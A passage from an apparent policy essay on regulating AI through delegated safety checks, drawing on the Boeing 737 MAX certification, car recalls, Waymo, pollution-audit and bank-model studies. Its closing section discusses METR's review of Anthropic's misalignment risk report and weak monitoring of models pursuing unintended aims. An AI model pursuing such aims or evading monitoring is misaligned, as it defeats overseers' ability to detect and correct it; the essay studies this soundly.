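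The contrast is weaker than it looks because the institute gave each company the rating of its riskiest use, while the Commission estimated a share of all applications. The companies averaged about four uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and spread at random, about 25% of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴). The study also left out the Article 6(3) exemption, which would lower the count further. The study therefore does not show that the Commission was wrong, but it does show how often a public description is too vague for an outsider to classify a product.

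An earlier study of the draft law, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), could not classify 40% of the systems it examined as either high-risk or not. None of the three studies gave the same system to several firms and compared their classifications, so how often firms would disagree is unknown. The Commission could run that experiment cheaply before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

Companies may also misclassify high-risk products deliberately to avoid the cost of compliance. The appliedAI Institute cites an estimate that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply for one high-risk product. If authorities had a 2% chance of catching a wrongly exempted product, the fine would have to be €10.8 million for the expected fine to equal even the €216,000 saved. With a 20% chance, the fine would have to be about €1.1 million, which a small company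 might be able to pay.

### What a workable line requires

Developers have to make the first classification because they know what they are building and there are far too many products for officials to sort. A public authority must be able to raise or lower their classifications. For general-purpose models, the initial compute threshold could be low if the duties attached to it were light. For example, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations might have to run a short set of standard danger tests and report the results, and only models that did alarmingly well would need a full review. By Ho's best guess, it would take two years before an ability that now requires 10²⁶ operations could be achieved with 10²⁴, which would give the regulator time to adjust the threshold.

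Classification also has to lapse when the facts behind it change. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a "substantial modification" offers a start, since it includes releasing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature that makes a new risk assessment necessary. But it applies only to models that are already above the threshold. A fuller set of triggers would also cover systems below it:

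- The developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or lets it use much more computing time.
- A provider sells the system for a new purpose, or a customer feeds it a new kind of personal data.
- A smaller model matches a reviewed model on a danger test, which suggests that the computation threshold is too high.
- An incident or complaint shows a kind of harm that the original assessment ruled out.

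Some new risks will not fit the existing categories. The European Commission can add uses to the EU AI Act's high-risk list without a new law, but only within the eight areas the Act already names. Adding a use outside those areas requires new legislation.

Triggers work only if somebody reports them, so officials also need to look for errors themselves. Where products are numerous, as with hiring tools, officials can check a random sample of the systems that providers have exempted. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the exemptions were wrong. They would also need to sample unregistered products, because a provider that never considered the law would not appear in the database.

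Sampling is much less useful for frontier models because there are few of them and missing a single dangerous one could be catastrophic, even if the average error rate is low. The regulator therefore has to accept reviewing some models that turn out to be harmless.

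## What happened when aircraft and car makers certified their own products

Once a regulator has chosen which systems to review, it has to decide how much of the review their makers may do themselves. In the AI debate, some cite the safety of American air travel as a reason to copy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Others cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in less than five months killed 346 people, as a reason not to trust companies with their own safety checks. Both examples come from a system in which the FAA let manufacturers do much of the certification work. American car makers have even more freedom, since they certify their own cars and don't need federal approval before selling a model.

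### How the FAA delegates certification

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, before airlines can fly a new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, describes how manufacturers do much of the certification work themselves. The FAA has delegated certification tasks for more than 50 years. Under its current programme, created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, it authorises a manufacturer to run a unit of employees who, on the agency's behalf, check the company's designs against federal rules and can approve them.

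Boeing had about 1,500 authorised representatives, whom it chose, paid and supervised. Previously, the FAA had appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The new programme put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's experts. This saved the agency time but made it harder for a worried representative to reach the FAA.

The FAA decides which parts of a project to delegate, reviews the representatives' work and issues the certificate. It can also take back delegated work. It meant to delegate familiar, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for its own engineers, but in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

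### How the 737 MAX's flight-control software changed

Boeing developed the MAX under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The plane's larger engines and their position made it less stable in certain conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too steeply, MCAS could push it down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

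In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing never told the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 system. They wrote in their minutes that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of the authorised representatives agreed to the plan. The House Committee accepts that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing called MCAS new in some of the information it gave the FAA. But the description made the software look routine, and the FAA gave it little attention.

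That year the FAA delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. In April 2015 it delegated more, but kept the safety analysis of the stabiliser, which covered the MCAS software. In December an authorised representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could make the software act in error. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. Boeing kept this design, although the version of MCAS on its military refuelling tanker used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

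Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On March 30, 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS operate at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether the Boeing employee who made the request knew about it.

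Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities later reviewed these events. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The team found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version.

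Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work to Boeing, reaching 79 of 91 tasks by November 2016. In December it accepted Boeing's stabiliser safety analysis and delegated the approval to the company. In January 2017 it rejected another safety analysis, which covered MCAS, because some information needed correcting, but it left Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the plane on March 8, 2017.

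On October 29, 2018, false readings from a sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia. The pilots, whose manual did not mention MCAS, lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The same problem had occurred on the plane's previous flight. An extra pilot in the cockpit on that flight had worked out that the crew should cut power to the stabiliser, but the captain's report left this out.

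On November 7 the FAA told airlines which procedure pilots should follow and let the MAX keep flying. On March 10, 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

### Disclosure, delegation and expertise

Boeing's failure to disclose what it knew could have caused the same trouble even if the FAA had delegated nothing, because FAA engineers depended on Boeing's documents and test results. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing had not reported the "scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to MCAS, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Boeing told the House Committee that it had informed regulators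 of the low-speed version many times and that FAA staff had watched it work during test flights. Both accounts may be right, because Courthouse News reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not.

Delegation also failed because safety concerns did not reach the regulator. The main argument for delegation is that a company's own people know its product best, and Boeing's authorised representatives did understand the plane well enough to ask the right questions. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside the company about false sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, as happened in both crashes. The representative did not tell the FAA, which representatives were supposed to act for. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived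 undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA also lacked the expertise to notice what was missing. Its Boeing office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 62 authorised representatives. Only six of the engineers were senior. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the international team found too few FAA specialists on the project, and that those specialists had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. The FAA produced 88 papers on particular features and issues of the MAX, but none specifically about MCAS.

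Better staff would still have had to work with inadequate rules. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel the transportation secretary appointed to review the FAA's aircraft certification process, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed that process for the MAX. The Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed in a 2021 audit. But the rules did not require anyone to test what would happen if MCAS malfunctioned and the pilots also made a mistake. An AI developer can likewise comply fully with a poor safety framework.

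The FAA also certified the MAX as a modification of a plane first approved in 1967, so it had to examine only the changes and the parts they affected. The international team thought this worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover how they combined. Experts told the Special Committee that applying for a new certificate would not have produced a safer plane. If they were right, a better way to examine interactions between old and new parts would have helped more than repeating the whole review.

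Nobody can be sure that the FAA would have caught the flaw if it had delegated none of the work. KPBS (2020) reported that the Special Committee found no evidence that the outcome would have been different. The international team thought FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would probably have discovered that it could overpower the pilots' controls. These findings are compatible, because FAA engineers working from Boeing's outdated documents might have missed the danger too. Requiring Boeing to report the redesign, and letting its representatives speak freely to the FAA, might have done more than having the FAA review the same documents itself.

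### Reform and the return of Boeing's authority

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 after several investigations, including one by the Senate Commerce Committee that drew on whistleblowers from the FAA and the industry. The law requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about new systems and changes to them. It also gives the FAA a say in who serves as a company's representatives and forbids companies to interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates the review of a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

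By then the FAA had let the MAX fly again, after requiring design changes. These included new software to prevent MCAS from activating by mistake and an alert to tell pilots when the plane's two sensors disagree, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. The agency also set up a technical advisory board to do secondary design reviews, as it later did for Boeing's 777X, according to a research guide from Union College. But the Senate Commerce Committee found that even in this closely watched review, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

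The FAA also took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm at the end of production that an individual plane is safe to operate. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing could issue some certificates again, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks.

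Over eight months, the FAA found comparable production quality whether Boeing or FAA staff issued the certificates, so it returned full authority to Boeing on July 20, 2026 (FAA, 2026; Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026). FAA inspectors will keep auditing Boeing's factories but can spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

The FAA and Boeing did the certification work in alternating weeks, which let the FAA test Boeing's reliability before it gave the work back. An AI regulator could check the makers of hiring tools in a similar way, by repeating a random half of their tests and comparing the results. Similar results would be reassuring only if the regulator's own tests were good, since both sides could miss the same fault.

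We can also learn little from the alternate weeks about the kind of delegation that failed with MCAS. The flaw was in the approved design, so even a plane built perfectly to that design would have had it. The FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegation, which also covers design work, for three years from June 2025. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 are still listed as open, including one to update the rules for modified aircraft.

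### The case for keeping delegation

The Special Committee warned against dismantling the delegation system. It reported that deaths on American airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. The choice of years exaggerates the improvement. Two American airliners crashed in 1996, killing 340 people, and the 2019 figure leaves out the Ethiopian crash because it involved a foreign airline. Even so, only one passenger died on American airlines between 2010 and 2018, when the country had more than ten million commercial flights a year. Such a record would be very unlikely if delegation were generally dangerous.

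The safety record from 2010 to 2018 is weaker evidence for the current form of delegation, because pilot training, air traffic control and better technology also made flying safer, and many of the planes in service then predated the programme that lets companies choose their own representatives. The House Committee points out that the FAA had to ground two Boeing models developed under that programme, the 787 in 2013 and the MAX in 2019, although it does not blame delegation for all their problems.

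Ending delegation would be expensive. If the FAA replaced Boeing's 1,500 representatives with its own staff at $200,000 each, it would spend $300 million a year on a single manufacturer. It could charge Boeing for the work, but it would still have to find the staff. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* notes that the FAA already struggled to attract and keep engineers because companies like Boeing paid more. Engineers who moved to the FAA in large numbers would also gradually lose touch with the daily design work that made their knowledge useful.

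Brookings therefore accepts delegation in some cases but sees particular risks when:

- the company gains from withholding information;
- the technology is hard for officials to understand;
- the agency lacks staff and money;
- the company has political influence over the agency.

All four applied to Boeing. Some analysts had expected manufacturers to be careful anyway, because crashes tend to happen soon after a mistake and investigators usually find the cause. Boeing cut corners despite the risk of being caught. AI developers may have less to fear from investigators, since it can be much harder to trace a fraud or a cyberattack to a decision made while training a model.

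### Car makers and the recall system

American car makers certify their own products under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The maker declares that each vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve the vehicle before sale. NHTSA tests some vehicles afterwards and investigates possible defects. A company that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and fix the affected vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses.

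Self-certification by car makers is not strictly delegation, because their engineers act only for the company, whereas a Boeing representative acts for the FAA. NHTSA has no certification work to take back, but it can order a recall for any defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even in a car that meets every standard. This lets officials deal with dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

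| | Aircraft | Cars | Frontier models under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the product before release | FAA staff and company employees acting for the FAA | Manufacturer | Developer |
| What they check it against | Federal safety standards | Federal safety standards | Developer's own framework |
| Official approval before release | Required | Not required | Not required |
| What officials can do about a danger found later | Ground the aircraft or order changes | Order a recall | Sue over violations, but not order a recall |

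California's frontier AI law resembles the car system but lacks that system's two main protections, common standards and recalls. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are closer to the car system because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

Recalls work best when a product's early failures are small and easy to notice. If one car in 100,000 has brakes that fail in its first year, a company that sells 500,000 cars can expect about five failures, which may be enough to reveal the defect before it harms many more people. If the first failure could kill thousands, a recall would come too late to save them. After the Lion Air crash killed 189 people, an investigation began immediately, but the FAA still did not ground the MAX in time to prevent the second crash.

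### Waymo's recalls and freeway suspension

Waymo's driverless taxis show how after-the-fact regulation works for an AI product. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

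California's response was proportionate because it stopped the cars from driving where they had shown a dangerous weakness without shutting down the whole service. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid relies on intermediate sanctions like this one. An AI regulator could similarly stop a model from browsing the internet or running code while leaving its other functions available.

By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). A company can often carry out a software recall by updating every car remotely, which is much faster than replacing a part, but one of Waymo's recalls had no fix yet. A recall can make a company responsible for solving a problem, but officials also need the power to restrict the product until a fix is available.

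Regulators can also compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about common accidents but much weaker evidence about rare ones, such as fatal crashes. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have fewer than three over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison. Cars with a low average crash rate can also handle specific situations badly, such as a closed freeway, so regulators need incident reports as well as crash rates.

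### Which lessons carry over to AI

The imbalance of expertise between regulators and companies is the problem that applies most directly to AI. The MAX case suggests that an AI regulator should have direct contact with the engineers inside each developer. If it lets a developer's employees do official safety work, it should approve their appointment, meet them without their managers and require them to report serious doubts even when no rule has been broken.

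AI developers also face commercial pressures similar to Boeing's. Senior managers on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing wanted to spare its customers the cost of simulator training. AI developers race to release models, and they have a reason to present a new model as a minor update if that would avoid a fuller review.

Changes after a review may be an even bigger problem for AI. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful by changing software, while the plane otherwise looked much the same. A developer can change a model just as quietly after its safety tests. Even if the developer had to report such changes, the regulator would also have to make sure that the news reached whoever approved the original safety analysis, which did not happen at the FAA.

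Aviation's engineering standards are harder to copy. Aircraft engineers have decades of experience with stalls, metal fatigue and engine failure, and they can often calculate how much stress a part will take. AI developers have no way to calculate whether a model will deceive its users. Even mature standards can be badly wrong about how people and software interact, as the FAA's four-second assumption shows, and that interaction is the part of aviation most like AI.

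Crash statistics are also hard to apply to AI. Aviation regulators can draw on millions of flights a year, and Waymo on millions of miles, but AI catastrophes are too rare to produce reliable statistics. AI companies have plenty of data on smaller failures, such as models that get around their safeguards, which can serve as warnings. However, a low rate of small failures would not prove that a large one was unlikely.

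Finally, aircraft change more slowly than AI models. The FAA spent five years certifying the MAX and still missed the danger in MCAS. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that reviewed only finished models would have far less time than the FAA had. This strengthens the case for examiners who follow a model throughout its development.

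## What studies of banking, pollution and food inspection show

The 737 MAX is a single case, so it cannot show how often self-checking fails or which remedies work. To learn this, researchers need many firms doing the same kind of check and an independent way to find out whether the firms were right. Pollution and banking meet both conditions, because many factories and banks do their own checks, and someone can take a second sample from a factory's waste pipe or wait to see which loans go bad.

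### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the regulator, which has about 20,000 plants to watch.

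The scheme limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some reports sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, auditors were probably often inventing readings instead of taking them.

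The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things over two years:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
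3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the pollution auditors reported with what the plants actually released.

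| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust, while the colleges found that 59% did. The reform removed most of the false reports, though far too many dust readings still fell just below the limit.

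Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system, where a lenient report could no longer win it business. Because the same firms reported more truthfully under the reform, the result can't be explained by the reform merely attracting more honest auditors.

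About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. Because the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where it polluted at more than ten times the limit. Plants therefore cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty, and otherwise mostly carried on as before.

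The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think they depend on one another. An auditor who earned a higher fee but didn't fear rechecks could pocket the money or return some of it to the plant, while one who feared rechecks but still needed the plant's business would have a reason to stay lenient. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution at the reformed plants had fallen for a year and then jumped just as the bonus began. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that random assignment or a central fund would work for IVOs without the other changes.

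Gujarat's old system already included weaker remedies. Plants had to change audit firms after three years, and the state could strike off dishonest auditors, yet 29% of readings falsely reported compliance. In Illinois's coming audits of AI developers, the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings, a protection that Gujarat's old system lacked. But a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year.

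The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors over a longer period. Roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and the reform did little to change that. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but they call those figures far from definitive.

An AI audit would also differ from a day's sampling at a textile plant, because the auditor would need time to learn a frontier developer's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. They add that auditors in a market with few firms may have more of a reputation to protect, but they doubt that this is enough without official oversight.

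### German banks and their own risk models

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Under the older rules, a bank needed about as much capital for a loan to a very safe company as for one to a shaky company, so it had little reason to prefer the safe one. Germany changed its rules in 2007 under an international agreement called Basel II. Banks could then choose to estimate each borrower's risk with their own statistical models, and lower estimates meant lower capital requirements.

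Suppose a bank lends €100 million and needs €8 million of capital. If its model rates the borrowers as safe enough to cut the requirement by 40%, the bank needs only €4.8 million and can use the other €3.2 million to support about €67 million of further lending on the same terms. The bank gains from a low risk estimate immediately, while any extra defaults come later.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used German records of individual loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the study (2014), they found that banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A bank that expected 20 defaults among 1,000 loans would therefore have 25 to 30.

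The financial crisis began soon after the new rules did, and banks might have failed to predict it even if they had built their models honestly. But banks moved to the new approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans made under the old and new approaches during the same crisis. Loans made under the models defaulted more often, even though the models had rated them as safer. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that lending staff knew about risks that the regulatory models left out.

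This result is a particular problem for delegation because supervisors had to approve the models before banks could use them. They had more staff, data and experience than any AI regulator has now, but they still accepted models that were biased in the banks' favour, perhaps because a small bias is hard to detect in a complicated model until losses occur.

A developer that tests its own models has a similar incentive, because a score above one of its risk limits means adding safeguards or delaying the release. It could get a convenient result without falsifying anything, for example by ending its search for dangerous abilities a week early or treating a borderline result as a pass.

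Large banks also gained at the expense of small ones, according to Behn and colleagues. Risk models are expensive to build, so a rule that rewards sophisticated self-assessment favours companies that can afford them. The same could happen in AI if developers could avoid a strict standard requirement by writing an elaborate safety case.

In 2017 international banking regulators continued to allow internal models but agreed on a floor, under which a bank's own models cannot reduce its measured risk below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, so officials do not have to find every error in it. An AI regulator could similarly require some safeguards for every frontier model, such as protecting its weights, whatever the developer's own tests found.

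The German study covers one country around the time of an unusual crisis, so the size of the error might differ elsewhere. But the incentive would be the same wherever a firm's own estimate determines how much it must spend on safety.

### Companies that promise to police themselves

Some companies do keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American industrial facilities that committed to policing themselves went on to comply better. They looked at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under a federal policy introduced during that period, a facility could avoid much of the usual penalty if it looked for its own violations, reported them and corrected them.

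Companies were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Perhaps a company that volunteers a promise is more likely to mean it than one trying to make an immediate threat go away, and regular inspections then keep the subject on its managers' minds.

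Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. This seriously limits self-regulation, because these are the facilities that most need to change. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could be useful but could not replace traditional enforcement.

The study was observational, and facilities that volunteer may differ in other ways from those that don't. However, inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which would tend to make heavily inspected facilities look worse. This makes it harder to dismiss the finding that these facilities kept their promises more often.

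The White House accord of September 2026 looks weak by this standard. Federal inspectors do not regularly visit the six companies that signed it. Some of those companies had federal contracts to protect, so it is hard to tell how voluntary their promises were.

### Plans for reducing toxic chemicals

Requiring firms to plan can work even when officials do not tell them what to put in the plan. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, examined 14 American states that made manufacturers review their production processes and plan how to reduce pollution. Massachusetts's toxic chemicals law is one example. Using data on about 31,000 plants across the country, Bennear found that plants under these laws reduced their releases of toxic chemicals more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place.

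The result supports Coglianese and Lazer's point that some firms would gain from acting on a hazard but never look for the opportunity. A plant can save money by wasting less of an expensive solvent. Frontier developers may find some similar savings. Better monitoring, for example, could reveal faults that annoy customers as well as dangers to the public. But delaying a profitable model for safety reasons only loses the developer money, and a duty to plan gives it no new reason to accept that loss.

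The plants themselves report the releases in these data to a national inventory. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of similar state programmes, points out that closer monitoring could make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Plants may start to report pollution they had left out if they expect officials to check their figures, but may report less than they release if they expect officials only to read them. Given the Gujarat auditors' reports, some of the improvement could be in the reporting rather than in the pollution.

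Gains from planning may also shrink with time. The first plan is likely to find the cheapest improvements, and later plans may become paperwork. This is a smaller danger for AI developers while each new model brings new hazards, but it would be a reason to check each year what a framework has changed in practice.

Coglianese and Lazer also warned that management-based rules entangle government with firms more than other kinds of regulation do, partly because what counts as good management is so unclear. Such rules produced measurable results in fourteen states when the aim was to release fewer pounds of toxic chemicals, but there is no comparable way to measure catastrophic AI risk.

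### Slaughterhouse employees who do inspectors' work

Meat inspection in American slaughterhouses is the closest match to delegation in the strict sense, because the government moved a task from its own inspectors to company employees. Traditionally, Department of Agriculture inspectors stood along the slaughter line and picked out diseased or damaged carcasses. In the late 1990s, the department began a pilot programme in which plant employees did this sorting first, which freed some inspectors to check hygiene and records elsewhere in the plant.

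The inspectors' union sued. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the law required officials to inspect the carcasses themselves, not just watch employees do it. The department put an inspector back at the end of each line and continued the pilot.

Whether the pilot made meat safer is still disputed. In 2011 the department evaluated 20 chicken plants and concluded that the new system was at least as safe as the old one. Two years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the department for comparing two short periods instead of using all the data from more than ten years, and for not evaluating the pilot's turkey plants.

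The department's own inspector general also looked at hog plants in 2013. Only five hog plants were in the pilot, but three of them were among the ten with the most recorded violations over several years. Inspectors at those plants had more time to look for violations away from the line, so they may have caught more of them. Plants had also volunteered for the pilot, which could have attracted either well-run plants or ones that wanted to run faster. With so few plants and no random assignment, the figures could not show whether the pilot led to more violations.

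The department nevertheless opened the new system to poultry plants across the country in 2014 and to hog plants in 2019. The hog rule also removed limits on line speed, but a federal court struck down that part in 2021 because the department had not considered the danger to workers. Removing the limits also made the delegation harder to defend, since the employees who had taken over the sorting could have had less time for each carcass.

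An AI regulator could avoid the department's mistake by deciding how to judge a pilot before it starts. It could randomly assign hiring tools to be assessed by either their makers or officials, then have a third party retest a sample from each group. The Gujarat experiment produced a clear answer in two years, while the slaughterhouse pilot ran for well over a decade without producing one.

### Four conditions and how far frontier AI meets them

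In these studies, firms and their auditors were more reliable when four conditions held. Frontier AI currently lacks most of these conditions, though governments could create some of them by changing the law.

**The checker does not depend on the firm for money.** In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully once plants could no longer choose or pay them. The German banks had the clearest conflict of interest because they assessed themselves. Illinois's auditors, the White House accord's auditors and the FRONTIER Act's IVOs would depend on the developers that hire them. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it can run its own evaluations.

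**Someone independent repeats part of the work.** Repeating 20% of readings was a strong deterrent in Gujarat because each auditor took so many. An auditor who faked 15 readings would have had about a 3.5% chance of escaping every recheck (0.8¹⁵). At the same rate, a private verifier that reported on one frontier developer twice a year would have a 64% chance of escaping (0.8²). With so few developers, a regulator would have to recheck every report, as ARI's plan would in its second phase. The rechecks would also be harder to interpret than those in Gujarat, because two teams that test the same model may find different abilities if one works longer or has better methods, while two laboratories that sample the same pipe should get similar numbers.

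**Firms expect inspection and know that they will be penalized for bad results.** Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity and often did. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company big enough to face it, and the state has no inspectors. The federal government has shown that it will restrict models, but this threat is a poor incentive for honest testing because the standard officials applied to Anthropic's Fable model was secret, whereas a plant in Gujarat could tell roughly which readings would get it closed. The EU has the legal powers but too few staff to make developers expect close inspection.

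**Later events show whether the check was right.** Defaults exposed the German banks' optimism within a few years, and a second water sample can expose a false audit within days. Developers' smaller failures can also be measured, such as how often users get around a model's safeguards. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such a record, and changing who pays the auditor would not solve this.

Hiring tools could meet all four conditions much more easily. Many companies make or use them, so random rechecks would work. Officials can also compare interview rates by age or race within months. The measured evidence therefore supports delegating checks on ordinary products, with checkers paid independently and their work rechecked, more than it supports delegating checks on frontier models, where governments most lack expertise.

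## Whether outsiders can check a frontier developer's safety claims

Checking a frontier developer's safety claims is harder than checking a pollution audit in Gujarat, where anyone who doubted the result could take another sample from the same pipe. An outsider has to read the developer's records, run separate tests or do both, and usually needs the developer's permission. In 2026 a nonprofit evaluator and a British government institute both examined some of the most capable models, which provides some evidence of how much such checks reveal.

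### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page assessment covering February to July. Part of it deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material the public could not see. They did not rerun Anthropic's tests or inspect its systems. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but it redacted nothing,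 and METR kept all its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But METR thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. As the models improve, that reason will stop applying, and Anthropic will have to rely on its safeguards and training, which METR found less convincing.

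Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably produce it too. Suppose a method gives a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a "low" rating would raise the probability that the risk is low from 50% to only 54% (0.95 ÷ 1.75).

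The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could not have known this without METR.

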